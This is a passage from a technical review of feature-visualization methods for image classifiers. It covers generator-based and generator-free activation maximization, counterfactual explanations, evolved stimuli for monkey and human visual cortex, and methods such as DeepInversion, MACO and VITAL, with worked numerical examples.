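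Although this reply shows that no readable picture comes from the classifier alone, some priors are safer than others. A penalty on differences between neighboring pixels can make an edge too smooth, but it can't add a lawn behind a mower. Reference photographs can introduce grass, but an investigator can look through them and remove the ones that contain it. What a generator has learned about grass is spread across its weights and is as hard to inspect as the classifier. The practical alternative is to keep the generator and its settings fixed and change the classifier, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their altered photographs. If grass appears behind the mower for one classifier and not for another of the same design, the difference must come from the classifiers. If it appears for both, it could come from either the classifiers or the generator. An investigator can find out which by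 testing the classifiers on photographs of mowers without grass.

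## Generators for new domains and for neurons in the brain, 2018 to 2025

A pretrained generator can draw only what its training images cover. The generator in DGN-AM was fairly loose in this respect, since it could also produce cut-up objects and false colors. Many other GANs make more realistic images of a narrower range of things. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, worked with an extreme case, a version of the generator StyleGAN2 that produces only faces. They used it to visualize channels in a network that they had retrained on photographs of celebrities, by solving

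$$w^* = \arg\max_w\; F_z(G(w)) - \lambda\lVert w-\hat w\rVert^2$$

Here $F_z$ is the average activation of channel $z$, and $\hat w$ is the center of the generator's latent codes, where the search starts. With a small $\lambda$, the search moved far from the center and the faces became caricatures.

The researchers also made a picture of each channel without a generator, using the Fourier coordinates and random transformations from *Feature Visualization*. The two pictures often seemed to show the same nonexistent person, which is good evidence that the shared features came from the network. Other features, such as the person's gender, could recur across runs and still be artifacts of the search.

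In another test, they damaged one unit by reversing the sign of its largest weights, a few at a time. After enough reversals, the search could no longer move away from $\hat w$. The generator still produces a face there, so someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the damaged unit detects faces.

### Classes missing from the generator's training images

If the generator's training images do not include the class under study, the search tends to return whichever class from those images activates the target unit most. For example, a generator trained without zebras might produce a horse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) wanted to solve this problem in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*. They also saw that leaving out a class could help show what the classifier has learned, because if a method can draw a zebra using an image set that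 contains none, the information about zebras must have come from the classifier.

The ProbeGAN method trains a new GAN instead of searching the codes of an existing one. The generator takes a class label as part of its input, and its training objective includes the classifier's activation for that class. Two discriminators keep the images natural. One handles the classes that appear in the image set. The other ignores labels and handles images of all classes, including the one missing from the set. If the missing class is zebra, neither discriminator has real zebra images for comparison, and the one without labels only requires the result to look like a natural image. The training signal to add stripes therefore has to come from the classifier.

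*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already described GAN training as a kind of activation maximization, in which the generator is trained to raise the activation of a neuron for the target class and the discriminator is trained to keep that activation low for unrealistic images. ProbeGAN adds a fixed classifier and aims to show what that classifier has learned.

Zhang and colleagues report that ProbeGAN's images of unseen classes had much higher quality than those of earlier methods. The design also partly shows where a picture's content comes from. If the image set contained no other striped animals, stripes on a generated zebra would be informative about the classifier, but grass under its feet would not, since it could have come from photographs of horses. However, an investigator has to train a GAN on images that exclude the class, whereas one pretrained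 generator can serve many classes and classifiers.

### Changing a real image until the class changes

Hospitals rarely have enough labeled scans to train a good GAN, and a clinician usually wants to know about one patient's scan rather than about tumors in general. *Explaining Clinical Decision Support Systems in Medical Imaging using Cycle-Consistent Activation Maximization* (Katzmann, Taubmann and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems with a method that edits real images. Its largest medical dataset had 780 images, while earlier GAN-based explanations of this kind had used between 60,000 and 220,000 training images.

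The method explains a classifier $C$ with two classes, such as benign and malignant. It trains two generators, each of which takes an image and returns a modified version of it. $G^+$ learns to make any image more malignant according to the classifier, and $G^-$ learns to make it more benign. The loss for $G^+$ has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cycle}}\big(x, G^-(G^+(x))\big) + L_{\text{sim}}\big(x, G^+(x)\big) + L_{\text{adv}}\big(G^+(x)\big) + L_{\text{AM}}\big(1, C(G^+(x))\big)$$

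- The **cycle loss** requires $G^-$ to be able to undo what $G^+$ did, so the modified image must retain enough information to reconstruct the original.
- The **similarity loss** penalizes differences between the original and the modified image in brightness, contrast and structure.
- The **adversarial loss** comes from a discriminator that compares the modified image with a real one, patch by patch.
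- The **activation loss** is small when the classifier gives the modified image a high probability of being malignant.

The last term of the paper's formula applies the classifier to $x$, but the text describes applying it to the generated image, and only that version would train the generator. The loss for $G^-$ is the same with the signs exchanged. Neither generator receives the image's true label.

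After training, the method compares the changes that the two generators make to one image:

$$R = \Delta(G^-(x), x) - \Delta(G^+(x), x)$$

where $\Delta$ measures the local difference between two images. Suppose a pixel inside a lesion has a brightness of 0.70. If $G^-$ darkens it to 0.30 and $G^+$ raises it to 0.75, then $R$ = 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and the map marks the pixel as evidence for malignancy. A pixel that both generators change by 0.10 gets a value of zero. The subtraction therefore removes changes that the generators make regardless of the class, such as a slight blur.

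Katzmann and colleagues tested the method on lung lesions from CT scans, breast ultrasound images, and two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. They first checked that the modified images changed the classifier's output in the right direction. They then asked people to rate the maps and those from three attribution methods, DeepSHAP, DeepTaylor and LRP. The ranks below show how reasonable the maps looked at a glance, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

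| Images | Number | Average output for originals | After $G^-$ | After $G^+$ | Average rank | DeepTaylor's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung lesions | 772 | 0.470 | 0.289 | 0.820 | 1.28 | 2.71 |
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 0.656 | 0.337 | 0.871 | 1.75 | 1.99 |
| Cats and dogs | 12,000 | 0.504 | 0.152 | 0.920 | 2.13 | 1.52 |
| Trucks and cars | 12,000 | 0.491 | 0.179 | 0.863 | 2.12 | 1.32 |

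The new method came first on both medical datasets and second to DeepTaylor on the photographs, which vary more and are harder for the two generators to convert. Its lead over DeepTaylor was statistically significant for the lung lesions but not for the ultrasound images. Each group had only 6 to 11 raters. Eight engineers with experience in medical algorithms, not radiologists, judged the lung images.

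The ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness. The raters judged whether a map looked reasonable, made sense and had good image quality, and saw only images that the classifier had labeled correctly. The ultrasound classifier recognized fewer than half of the negative images in the test set. A faithful explanation of such a classifier might well look unreasonable and so receive a low rating. The shifts in the classifier's output are better evidence, because they confirm that the edited features affect that output, at least in combination.

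### How a counterfactual differs from an archetype

The edited scans are closely related to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a particular image with the smallest change found that gives it a different class, whereas an archetype is optimized further, to the highest activation that can be found.

A linear classifier of two-pixel images shows the difference between an archetype and a counterfactual. Let the score be $3a + 4b$, with a positive score meaning "malignant". The archetype of norm 1 is (0.6, 0.8), as before. The benign image (1, −1) has a score of −1. The nearest point on the boundary is (1.12, −0.84), where the score is exactly zero, and any further step in the same direction changes the classification to malignant. This counterfactual looks almost the same as the original image and nothing like the archetype. It shows what would have to change in this image, but another image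 could need a much larger or smaller change. In a deep network, the direction of the change could differ as well.

A counterfactual must change the class, so unlike Montavon and colleagues' local archetype, it cannot turn into the starting photograph. Katzmann and colleagues encourage the change with a penalty rather than strictly requiring it, so their generators can fail to change the class. The average output of 0.289 after $G^-$ suggests that the classifier still labeled some lesions malignant.

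Counterfactuals can also support general statements about a classifier. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, explain face classifiers with pretrained generators, which need not have seen the classifier's training data. They train a small network to predict how to shift a latent code so that an attribute such as baldness changes, and then count how often the label changes too. The probability of necessity is

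$$\text{NEC} = P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow\hat a}\mid a, y)$$

which is the share of images with attribute value $a$ and a favorable label $y$ that would get the unfavorable label $\hat y$ if the attribute were changed to $\hat a$. If 200 faces with hair get the label "attractive" and making them bald removes the label from 60, the score is 0.3. The probability of sufficiency measures the reverse, how often a change of attribute turns an unfavorable label into a favorable one.

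These scores depend on what the generator changes. In the images that Alipour and colleagues show, other attributes changed along with the intended one. They consider this more realistic, since attributes such as baldness and age occur together. But if making a face bald also makes it older, a change of label might be due to age. The lawn behind the mower raises the same problem. With a counterfactual, though, an investigator can compare the image with the original to see what else changed. This is also true of more recent counterfactuals made with diffusion models.

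### Examining thousands of units with one generator

The methods so far need a new search or a newly trained network for each question. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, found a cheaper way to visualize every unit in a classifier's penultimate layer, the one just before the class scores. They used StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can generate images of all the ImageNet classes from one latent space. For each class they studied, they generated 5,000 images from known codes $w$, ran the images through the classifier, and recorded the penultimate activations $r$. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the code from the activations:

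$$\tilde w = Ar + b$$

To visualize unit $j$, they take the activations for one image, vary that unit between its lowest and highest observed values, and generate a picture at each step. This requires no search. Because the map from activations to the code is linear, raising the unit by $\delta$ moves the code by $\delta$ times column $j$ of $A$, in the same direction for every image.

The main classifier was a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in this layer, too many to inspect by eye. The researchers therefore trained another network to outline nine parts of a dog, such as ears, eyes and legs, from five labeled images per class. For each part, they measured area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, which gives 45 numbers per image. To find out whether a unit affects one part or many, they put the changes in the nine areas into a list $x$ and computed its sparsity:

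$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{9} - \lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{9}-1}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only the ears change, the ratio is 1 and the sparsity is 1. If all nine parts change equally, the ratio is 3 and the sparsity is 0.

A few units had very high sparsity and changed mainly one feature, such as the length of the legs or ears. Many others changed several parts together, often the snout, ears and head. Wehrheim and colleagues also ran the modified images through the classifier. Some units changed the average probability of a breed by more than 0.15, and a few did so for several breeds, but no single unit changed the Border Collie's probability much. This test is important because the regression alone shows only which codes accompany which activations among StyleGAN-XL's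 images. If long ears usually accompany whatever excites a unit, they can appear in the picture without affecting the unit.

The same link can produce counterfactuals by shifting the activations until the classifier's prediction changes, for example from "pug" to "Chihuahua". The images just before and after the change looked identical, although the probability had jumped. A minimal counterfactual may therefore be of little use to a viewer, who has to look at a longer stretch of the path to see differences such as the ears growing. All of these results are for generated images, because StyleGAN-XL does not capture the full variety of real photographs. The method also does not yet work for vision transformers.

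### Search without gradients

Every method so far requires the gradient or a full record of the network's activations. Neither is available for a neuron in a living brain. An experimenter can show the animal an image and count how often the neuron fires, but cannot backpropagate from the neuron to the pixels. Trying every image is impossible, since there are about $10^{3010}$ possible images of 100 by 100 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white.

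Estimating the gradient of a neuron's response by changing one input at a time would be slow and unreliable. At five images per second, a single step would take more than eight hours for an image with 154,587 values. Searching the 4,096 numbers of a DGN-AM code instead would reduce this to about 14 minutes. But a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next, and this noise would swamp the effect of one small change.

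Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluate a method that combines a generator with a genetic algorithm, which needs only the responses:

1. Generate a set of images from random codes.
2. Show each image and record the neuron's firing.
3. Select the codes whose images produced the strongest firing.
4. Combine parts of the selected codes into new codes, and change some of the numbers at random.
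5. Generate images from the new codes and repeat from step 2.

The combination step can bring together useful parts of different codes. If a neuron's response is the sum of two numbers in the code, the codes (3, 0) and (0, 4) produce responses of 3 and 4. Taking the first number from the first code and the second number from the second code gives (3, 4), which produces a response of 7. Unlike the evolutionary search that Nguyen and colleagues ran on classifiers in 2014, this search uses a generator to keep the candidates natural.

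Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on units of artificial networks as stand-ins for neurons, because many of their comparisons would have been impractical in an animal.

### Images evolved from the firing of monkey neurons

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, ran this loop with a DGN-AM-type generator on neurons in the visual cortex of awake macaques. The evolved images activated the neurons more strongly than large numbers of natural images did. Neurons also responded more strongly to images outside the search if those images resembled the evolved ones.

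The second result is more informative, because a search that selects for high firing will yield high measurements even if it has no real effect. If 30 images all truly produce 20 spikes per second, and the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest measurement will typically be about 30. To test the search fairly, researchers have to measure the selected images again or, better still, predict a new result.

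Some of the evolved images looked like faces or familiar objects, but people may see what they expect to see. Yong (2019), writing in The Atlantic, warned that the method could become "a glorified Rorschach test". A red patch, for example, might or might not be the collar of a particular individual the monkey knew. To guard against misreading the images, the team used a separate algorithm to check that those they took for faces resembled faces more than other natural photographs did.

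The generator also determines which preferences researchers can find in a neuron. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a later macaque study, this generator is more expressive than an ordinary GAN. Codes not used in its training can produce contours, spots and textures that do not form an object. It is therefore a weaker prior and can show that a neuron prefers a curve without drawing the animal the curve belongs to. Studying neurons seems to require this flexibility. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that one neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, which have little in common as objects.

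That study used each neuron's firing to guide two searches in parallel, one with a DGN-AM-type generator and the other with BigGAN, which generates whole objects. A feature that appears in both results is less likely to be an artifact of either generator. An investigator could do the same with a classifier unit. Szabó and colleagues made a similar comparison between pictures made with and without a face generator.

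### Synthesis from a model of the neurons

Two other groups took a less direct route in 2019. They recorded neurons' responses to many images, fitted a network to predict those responses, used ordinary gradient ascent on the network to synthesize new images, and showed these to the animals. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, did this for V4, an intermediate area of the macaque visual cortex, and drove the targeted sites to respond more strongly than they did to natural images. Walker and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, worked with the primary visual cortex of mice. Their images excited the neurons more than control images did and were often more complex than the striped patches that textbooks describe as the preferred stimulus in that area.

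The genetic algorithm needs no model of the neuron, so a model's errors cannot mislead it, but it uses recording time on every candidate image. A fitted model can evaluate any number of candidates without more recording. However, the model may be wrong, and gradient ascent tends to find images for which it predicts a very strong response that the neuron does not produce.

In the animal experiments, a model guides the search for an image and the neuron's response is the score, so the model's prediction can fail. A classifier allows no such test, because the network that guides the search also scores the result, and a high score is guaranteed whether the image looks like a volcano or colored noise. The closest equivalent for a classifier unit is the other test that Ponce and colleagues used, which checks whether a photograph's similarity to the archetype predicts how strongly the unit responds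 to it, using only photographs that played no part in the search. Even a successful prediction in an animal does not show which part of the image mattered, because a neuron that fires for a synthetic face may be responding only to its outline.

### Human brain imaging in 2025

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, measured in small volumes called voxels that each contain many neurons. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* applies a generator and an evolutionary search to models of the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. The models predict each region's response from activations in a late layer of EmoNet, a network that classifies images by emotion. The search looks for generator codes whose images maximize the predicted response. Testing whether these images strongly activate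 the amygdala itself requires scanning people while they view them.

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, scanned people while they viewed synthesized images. They first ran frames from natural movie clips through Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet, and took about 78,000 activations per frame from layers throughout the network. They then used linear regression to predict each voxel's response to the same clips from these activations. The regression weights served as an extra layer on top of the network, so each voxel could be treated like any other unit. They synthesized the images without a generator, using 2,500 steps of gradient ascent with random transformations and Fourier coordinates.

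The results matched what neuroscientists already knew about several brain areas. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had a high-contrast patch in the part of the visual field that those voxels represent. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene areas contained things like buildings and streets. Since the prior contained no model of faces, the eyes and mouths must have come from the network and the regression weights.

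In the main test, the researchers made images for five whole regions and showed them to two people. Four of the five regions responded more strongly, on average, to the images made for them than to images made for the others. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person, and only in the fusiform face area for the other. The researchers then made images from four people's data and showed them to four other people. The images had a significant effect in an early visual area, a body area and the face area, so they captured something that different brains share.

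These comparisons show that the images are selective for their regions, but not that they are the best possible images, since the competitors were synthetic images made for other regions rather than the strongest natural photographs. Descriptions of what the images contain also still depend on visual judgment. But researchers can use the method to decide where to look next. Images generated for voxels in the posterior parietal lobe were scene-like, consistent with a scene area that another group had recently reported there. Images for voxels just behind a known scene area contained shapes like upright bodies, which Shinkle and Lescroart consider a new finding that needs its own experiment.

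## Better images without a generator, 2019 to 2026

When a generator is used to make an archetype, details such as the lawn behind a mower may come from the generator rather than the classifier. Since 2019, several groups have tried to make readable archetypes without a second trained network. Some changed how the classifier was trained, and others applied stronger priors during the search.

### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

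Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to changes that a person would hardly notice. For each training photograph, the procedure first looks for the small change that most increases the classifier's error. It then adjusts the weights so that the classifier gets the changed photograph right. The aim is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

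where $L_\theta$ is the classifier's loss on a photograph $x$ with label $y$, $\delta$ is the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm it can have. A classifier trained this way is called robust.

Suppose two patterns distinguish dogs from cats. One is a single input value that equals 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The other is a faint pattern across 100 values, each 0.05 for dogs and −0.05 for cats. A change of norm 0.6 to a dog image can move every faint value to −0.01, which reverses the faint pattern, but it can lower the single strong value only to 0.4. A classifier that relied on the faint pattern alone would fail, so adversarial training discourages relying on it. Gradient ascent on an ordinary classifier produces noise largely because faint patterns can raise the score so much. They can't do this in an adversarially trained classifier, so gradient ascent has to make larger, more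 visible changes.

It is less clear why these changes look like parts of real objects. *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis with robust classifiers, cites two competing explanations, one that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features and another that it keeps the gradients close to the set of natural images.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one ResNet-50 with adversarial training and one without. They maximized the activation of single units in the penultimate layer, starting from noise or random photographs, with no penalty, blur or random transformation. For the ordinary network, the result often resembled the starting image or an indistinct pattern. For the robust network, each unit gave a recognizable feature that stayed the same across starting points. Each feature also appeared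 in the test photographs that most activated its unit, which is good evidence that it was not an artifact of the search.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, applied the same idea to whole classes. They drew a random starting image $x_0$ from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the class's photographs, then used gradient steps to find

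$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

On ImageNet, the images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for the generator BigGAN. This score is high when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. But the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of a set of images are from those of real photographs, was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagree because their images are essentially adversarial examples. Such images often fool other classifiers too, so the separate classifier's confidence is a poor measure of realism.

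This is close to the ideal method for studying a robust classifier, at least when the search starts from noise. The only prior is the one the classifier learned in training, so everything in the picture comes from the network under study. The method exposed a weakness when Santurkar and colleagues tried to turn horses into zebras with a classifier trained on only those two classes. One type of robust classifier seemed to rely on the background, and the method failed to produce convincing zebras. An explanation should reveal this kind of problem, although it counts as a failure in image editing.

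The pictures from a robust network do not explain an ordinary classifier, however, because the two networks have different weights and robust training suppresses patterns that an ordinary network can use. Those patterns may also help in classifying real photographs. The robust ImageNet network that Santurkar and colleagues used was only 45 percent accurate, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76 percent. If a hospital wants to check a classifier it already uses, a readable archetype from a robust replacement won't show what the original responds to.

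### Statistics stored in the classifier

In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) introduced DeepInversion, a method for getting much more realistic images from ordinary convolutional networks. They wanted to train a new network to imitate an existing one, and needed substitutes for training photographs that were unavailable. DeepInversion relies on batch normalization, a type of layer found in most convolutional networks of the time. During training, such a layer rescales each channel by the mean and variance of its activations over a batch of images, and keeps running averages of both for later use. A trained network therefore contains a rough summary of how its channels responded to the training photographs.

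DeepInversion starts from noise and minimizes

$$L(x,c) + \alpha_1 R_{\text{TV}}(x) + \alpha_2\lVert x\rVert_2 + \alpha_3\sum_l\Big(\lVert\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\rVert_2 + \lVert\sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\rVert_2\Big)$$

The first term is the classification loss for class $c$, and the next two are the total variation and L2 penalties. In the last term, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances of the channels in layer $l$ for the synthetic images, and $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the stored values. If the search fills a picture with dog ears, the ear channel's mean rises far above its stored value, and the penalty grows.

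Yin and colleagues tested images made from a ResNet-50 on four other ImageNet classifiers, which gave 80 to 94 percent of them the intended label. For images made without the last term, the figure was 7 to 28 percent. The team also trained a new network using only 140,000 synthetic images and the original network's outputs for them. It reached 73.8 percent accuracy on real photographs, compared with 77.3 percent for the original.

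Many images had fitting backgrounds, such as clouds around a balloon or water around a catamaran. The stored statistics combine all 1,000 classes and do not record which class goes with clouds, so the association between balloons and clouds very likely came from the classifier's weights.

DeepInversion works less well when it generates one image at a time. It matches the statistics of a whole batch to stored values that describe many photographs together, and a single picture of a candle need not match the average of all classes. When Görgün and colleagues ran DeepInversion on ResNet-50 in batches of 64, a separate image classifier recognized 29.9 percent of the results. When they generated one image at a time, the classifier recognized 4.7 percent.

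Different patterns of activation can also have the same mean and variance. Suppose a channel has activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) at four positions in a photograph and (2, 2, 2, −2) in a synthetic image. Both lists have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3, so the penalty is zero, although the photograph has one strong response and the synthetic image has three moderate ones.

DeepInversion is also unsuited to vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. Its layers update every token using information from all the others, a process called attention. Vision transformers normally use layer normalization, which computes a new mean and variance for each input and stores neither, so the search has no saved statistics to match.

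### Fixing the strength of every frequency

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues sought a method that would work on transformers without a learned image prior. They first examined why the Fourier coordinates used in *Feature Visualization* stopped working on newer networks. Those coordinates slow the growth of high frequencies but do not prevent it. They made images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and found much more energy at high frequencies than in ImageNet photographs. They did not find this excess in images made for older networks such as VGG.

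Their method, MACO, separates the two properties of each wave in an image. The magnitude $r$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi$ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a collection of photographs and searches only over the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(re^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lvert\mathcal{F}(x)\rvert\big]$$

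Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $a$ is the unit's activation, and $\tau$ is a random transformation. The choice of phase is based on perception experiments, which found that people recognize objects mainly by the phases of the waves and much less by their magnitudes.

A row of four pixels with the values (2, 0, −2, 0) contains a single wave of strength 2. A unit with weights (0, 3, 0, −1) has an activation of 0 for this row. Shifting the wave's phase by a quarter of a cycle gives (0, 2, 0, −2) and raises the activation to 8, the highest value any phase can produce. Ordinary gradient ascent could raise it further by increasing the contrast, but MACO can't, because it keeps the magnitude of each frequency fixed. The sum of the squared pixel values depends only on these magnitudes, so MACO fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan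 and colleagues did in 2009, and also fixes how much each frequency contributes to it.

The procedure is:

1. Compute the average magnitudes once from a set of photographs.
2. Start with random phases.
3. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and convert the result to an image.
4. Add a little random noise, cut out a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, and enlarge the crop.
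5. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the phases and update them.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 256 steps.

Backpropagation to the phases passes through the pixels, so MACO gets the gradient for each pixel without extra computation. It averages these gradients over the search to make a transparency mask, which keeps the areas that the search worked on most and fades out the rest. The mask is useful because the magnitudes are fixed, so every frequency has to appear at its average strength. Even if the unit would respond best to an object against an empty sky, the frequencies not needed for the object fill the background with texture.

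The magnitudes add little outside information, since they contain no objects. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like blurry clouds, so any recognizable shape in a MACO image comes from the search. Still, the constraint can hide features that the classifier responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

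They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a search over pixels, using 500 ImageNet classes and three classifiers, two of them transformers. MACO did best on every score they report. For a standard vision transformer, its FID was slightly better than the Fourier method's, at 241.7 compared with 257.8. The methods differed more in how well their images transferred to other networks. Depending on the pair of networks, six other classifiers gave the intended label to 48 to 97 percent of the MACO images and 20 to 64 percent of the Fourier images.

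The researchers also removed parts of MACO one after another and measured the target logit in FlexiViT, one of the two transformers. The logit was about 5 for the full method. It rose to 8.2 without the random crops and to 11.7 without the noise as well, while the FID worsened from 211 to 325. The more natural images therefore produced weaker responses. The readable MACO image is far from the input that activates the unit most, and the researchers chose the balance between naturalness and activation.

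To test whether people learn anything from the images, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 participants online and analyzed the answers of 174, after excluding those who scored significantly below chance. In each question, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a gray square over a different part, and chose which copy the classifier would score higher for a given class. One group saw no synthetic images, one saw Fourier images, one saw MACO images with the mask, and one saw MACO images without it.

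MACO images without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no images, and by 1.9 compared with Fourier images. A person who would get 60 percent right without images would get about 79 percent right with these. Fourier images did not help significantly, and neither did adding the mask to MACO. However, all the units were output classes such as "broccoli" and "peacock", so participants who recognized the object could often reason from common sense. In a pilot study with different placements of the square, people who saw no synthetic images were already right 83 percent of the time, so the researchers changed the placements.

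### Matching the activations of photographs

Görgün and colleagues thought the images from MACO were still too repetitive. Their method, VITAL, looks for an image whose activations throughout the network have the same distribution as those of real photographs, rather than one that maximizes the unit's activation. For a class, the reference set is 50 random photographs of that class. For an internal unit, it is the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

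VITAL compares the two distributions by sorting. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of (5, 1, 4, 2) in the synthetic image and (0, 6, 1, 1) in a reference photograph. Sorting the reference values gives 0, 1, 1 and 6. The method then assigns them to the positions of the synthetic image by rank. The highest synthetic activation, 5, gets the target 6. The next highest, 4, gets 1, as does 2, and the lowest, 1, gets 0. The targets in their original order are (6, 0, 1, 1), and the loss is the mean squared difference:

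$$\frac{(5-6)^2+(1-0)^2+(4-1)^2+(2-1)^2}{4} = 3$$

The gradient with respect to the four activations is (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5). Reducing the loss therefore strengthens the first response and weakens the others, most of all the second-strongest, which is at the third position. The method thus discourages a second copy of an object that appears only once in the photographs. The loss between (2, 2, 2, −2) and (4, 0, 0, 0) is 4, so it also distinguishes the two lists that DeepInversion could not.

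If there are several photographs, VITAL sorts the activations of each and averages the sorted lists. With a second reference of (2, 0, 8, 2), the averages are 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 7. The full loss sums the results for all channels in about five layers and adds small total variation and L2 penalties. The search starts from a random image, shifts it slightly at every step and ends by applying a transparency mask like MACO's.

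Sorting discards position, so it removes the difference between the reference photograph, whose strong response was at the second position, and the synthetic image, whose strong response was at the first. A cat's eyes can therefore end up in the wrong place without any direct penalty. Deeper layers respond to whole arrangements and can correct some of these errors, but Görgün and colleagues report such failures, including a distorted Persian cat and an ambulance that people found hard to interpret.

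For internal units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit before matching. If a unit detects a bird's beak, the patches that activate it most strongly may also contain grass, and matching all their activations would copy the grass into the picture. The relevance comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that divides a unit's activation among the earlier activations that contributed to it, so the correction depends on LRP's accuracy. For example, a grass channel with an activation of 5 and a relevance of 0 gets a weighted value of 0, while a beak channel with an activation of 4 and a relevance of 0.5 gets a value of 2.

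### How VITAL compares with earlier methods

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class on five classifiers: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt, and two large vision transformers, ViT-L/16 and ViT-L/32, with 16- and 32-pixel patches. The table shows how often each classifier gave its own images the intended label, their FID, and how often CLIP, a separate network that matches images to written descriptions, gave them that label. All FID values use ResNet-50 features, and lower is better.

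| Classifier | Method | Own label (%) | FID | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MACO | 29.4 | 360.7 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DeepInversion | 100.0 | 35.8 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50 | VITAL | 99.9 | 58.8 | 66.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | MACO | 9.2 | 418.6 | 9.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | DeepInversion | 100.0 | 93.3 | 10.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | VITAL | 99.9 | 79.4 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt | MACO | 66.1 | 369.6 | 7.2 |
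| ConvNeXt | VITAL | 100.0 | 88.6 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | MACO | 44.3 | 371.5 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | VITAL | 99.8 | 128.0 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L/32 | MACO | 24.9 | 280.8 | 17.5 |
| ViT-L/32 | VITAL | 89.6 | 174.3 | 56.0 |

CLIP recognized 65 to 71 percent of the real photographs that the classifiers had labeled correctly, only slightly more than the share of VITAL's images it recognized. DeepInversion had a better FID than VITAL on ResNet-50, but CLIP recognized far fewer of its images, which is a reason not to rely on either score alone.

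The MACO results call for some caution. ResNet-50 gave the intended label to only 29.4 percent of the images, which is odd because they were made to raise its logit for that label. Fel and colleagues had found that six other networks recognized 82 to 97 percent of the MACO images they made from a similar residual network. Görgün and colleagues used their own implementation, with smaller images and a different optimizer, which may explain some of the gap.

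They also compared synthetic images for 90 internal units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most. A VITAL image activated its unit more strongly than a randomly chosen one of these photographs 56 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the Fourier method and 26 percent for MACO. The last two methods maximize activation, yet their images usually activated the unit less than the photographs did. The random crops and noise that make these images readable probably reduce the activation, as they did in the tests on FlexiViT.

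VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to process the reference photographs. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds, and DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. VITAL takes two to three minutes to generate an image for an internal unit.

In a user study with 58 volunteers, VITAL did best on all three tasks. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how well class images fitted a given word, then rated how well images of internal units matched patches that activate those units, and finally described some class images in their own words. The last task is the most informative because participants did not know what they were supposed to see. A language model measured how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

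The second part is much weaker evidence. VITAL makes its picture by matching the patches that most activate a unit. Participants then judged whether the picture resembled such patches, so a method that copied the patches and ignored the unit would have scored well.

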